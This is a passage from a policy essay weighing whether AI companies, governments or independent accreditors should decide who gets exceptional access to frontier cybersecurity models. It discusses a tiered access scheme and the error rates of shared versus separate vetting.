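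The order doesn't define a trusted partner. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but was concerned about how the government would choose the partners, Newsday reported. The framework might explain this, but the White House has no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Only participating companies would know the details. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates asked the president in September to release the framework.

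Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to score well, or badly, on them. Secrecy about how partners are chosen is harder to justify, because a hospital can't show that it meets conditions it isn't allowed to read. A drug researcher facing refusal can demand a hearing, but the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a hospital that officials passed over couldn't rely on it to challenge them.

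The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. None of them concerns vetting users, at least as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord. An auditor could still look at exceptions, because the controls are supposed to cover cybersecurity and biological risks while a model is in use, and careless approvals would increase both. The companies have agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

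The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that rules of this type cover what developers must do as their models become more capable, but barely cover who may use them.

### When a government shares the decision

The best reason to involve a government is that it can know things a company can't. When a foreign intelligence service sets up a front company with genuine paperwork, only another intelligence service is likely to know who funds it. Anthropic's joint review of Specialized Access with the US government, the closest existing example, can draw on this kind of knowledge.

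That review also covers a small group, and officials would struggle to review thousands of ordinary penetration testers in the same way. The US programme for dangerous pathogens gets far fewer new applicants, and some of them still wait for years.

The main danger is that officials will decide for reasons unrelated to the applicant. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove. The government gave a different reason for the June order, the risk of jailbreaks. But a government in a dispute with an AI company could hurt it by delaying approvals for its customers, who would have trouble proving that the dispute caused the delay. The NSA protects American networks but also gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign ones, so it may prefer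 that some defenders abroad don't get the best tools.

In its statement of June 12, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, as part of a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The same standards would be reasonable for any government role in choosing users. Applicants would then know the criteria and the deadline, and would get reasons for the decision unless those reasons were secret.

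### When an independent body decides

An independent accreditor would not sell models or conduct foreign policy. Someone other than Anthropic could decide the application of the start-up that competes with Claude Security, and a small testing firm could apply once rather than to each provider. The nearest existing example is probably CREST, an industry body whose accreditation Anthropic accepts as evidence that a testing firm is genuine. But Anthropic still makes the final decision, and CREST accredits firms for security testing in general.

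Toh and Jain propose something much broader. They would sort AI systems into three tiers:

- **Tier 1** is for learning. Its systems have limited abilities, and anyone can use them anonymously.
- **Tier 2** is for research and development. Users register and identify themselves, and the checks get stricter as the systems become more capable.
- **Tier 3** is for systems at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations get access, and the provider records what they do.

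Four factors determine a system's tier: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), how serious the consequences could be in its field (D), and its intended use and safety record (S). Each factor points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest of the four:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

For example, a school tutoring program might be in Tier 1 based on its purpose, but the ability to act on its own for long periods could put it in Tier 3.

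Toh and Jain also compare who could run the tiers. Developers can act quickly, but nobody independent verifies their decisions. Regulators have authority but are slow and can make only coarse distinctions. Toh and Jain therefore prefer independent evaluators such as national AI safety institutes, with an international body publishing common criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards.

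Access should narrow as risk rises, but this rule is hard to apply to one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same underlying abilities. If the evaluator scores those abilities, both belong in Tier 3 and the public loses access to Fable, because in this scheme a harmless purpose can't lower the tier that capability requires. If the evaluator scores Fable with its safeguards on, it might fit in Tier 2, but then the tier depends on how well the safeguards work, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June.

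Taking the highest score could also burden small organisations. A model with modest abilities that helps run a rural water plant would go into Tier 3 because of its field, so the plant's two technicians would face the strictest vetting to use it.

Toh and Jain's formula also leaves out benefits. It sets the breadth of access as wide as possible while keeping expected risk below a ceiling that the regulator chooses. Two systems with the same risk would therefore get the same access, even if one protected a million hospital patients and the other saved its users a few hours. A regulator could raise the ceiling for the more useful system, but the formula doesn't include a way to calculate by how much.

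The comparison with the IETF supports shared rules for exceptions better than it supports a shared body that decides who gets one, because the IETF has never had to decide whether a particular person may go online. National AI safety institutes are usually part of a government, so independence from AI companies doesn't guarantee independence from politicians. In the United States, officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports. Toh and Jain concede that restricting the strongest systems concentrates capability in fewer hands.

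Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) proposes third-party oversight of AI deployments, though not accreditation of individual users. The consultancy declares an interest because it helped build one of the arrangements the paper cites. The paper leaves open who would accredit the overseers, how to handle conflicts of interest, how to avoid depending on too few overseers, and who would be liable for their mistakes. Anyone who set up an accreditor for users would have to answer the same questions.

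### Would shared accreditation spread mistakes?

Suppose there are three AI providers, and each wrongly approves 5% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 10% of honest ones. A single accreditor that serves all three makes mistakes at the same rates. Everyone wants access to all three providers. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that the three providers' mistakes are unrelated.)

| | Three separate checks | One shared check |
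|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicant gets into at least one provider | 14.3% | 5% |
| Malicious applicant gets into all three | About 0.01% | 5% |
| Honest applicant gets into none | 0.1% | 10% |

Shared accreditation spreads mistakes, and an attacker who passes the check gets access to every model it covers. But it also prevents an attacker from applying to one developer after another until one says yes, which separate checks allow. An attacker would often need only one model to commit the crime, and in those cases the shared check is safer.

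Honest applicants do much worse under a shared check. One in ten ends up without access, compared with only one in 1,000 under separate checks, where a researcher whom one company misjudges can apply to another. A mistaken withdrawal would also spread from one company to others. The people who lost Daybreak Blue through OpenAI's technical fault in August could still apply to Anthropic. If both companies had relied on one accreditation, the fault could have cut them off from both.

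In practice, the companies' mistakes are partly related, so the true difference is smaller than in the table. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona to check identities, so a forged passport that gets past Persona at one company may well get past it at the other. Applicants therefore already face some of the risk of a shared system, but still have to apply to each company separately.

In a better design, providers would share facts but make their own decisions. The shared record could show that Persona confirmed a tester's identity in March, that her firm is registered, and that a named client confirmed her last test. Providers should also share warnings about misuse, since an attacker banned by one company can try another the same day. But a provider that receives a warning should briefly suspend the account and look at the evidence before it bans anyone. If the record is wrong, the body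 that keeps it can correct it for every provider.

This suggests dividing the work. Companies should decide ordinary applications, using published criteria, because they know their models and can respond fastest. A government should join in only where its intelligence information is likely to matter and there are few applicants, as with tests of power grids or the most dangerous virology. An independent body should keep the shared record and hear complaints from people a company has a motive to refuse, such as its competitors and critics.

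### Who gets left out

Researchers outside the United States depend on decisions by a government that doesn't answer to them. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needs its own AI. A foreign hospital that relies on Mythos to defend its network should keep an open-weight model ready in case it suddenly loses access.

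Excluding foreigners can make Americans less safe too. Much of the software that American companies run is open source, and its maintainers live all over the world. If a maintainer in Brazil can't use a model that finds the flaws in her code, her American users stay exposed to them.

Small organisations often lack the staff to apply for an exception. The June 2 executive order directed the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This is a useful role for a government because these organisations bring an AI company little revenue but protect many people. A government could also vouch for applicants, since a state health department, for example, already knows which rural hospitals are real.

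OpenAI has offered $1 billion in credits for using its models to defenders who can't pay. Credits cover the price but don't make anyone eligible, so a freelancer with $10,000 in credits still couldn't apply for Daybreak Red. A company that gives out credits is also choosing again which defenders to favour, so it should publish its criteria for that choice too.

OpenAI has also made an offer to Ukraine. Deciding which countries get help with their defences is partly foreign policy, so a government has a much better claim to be consulted about that than about an exception for a freelancer who looks for browser bugs.
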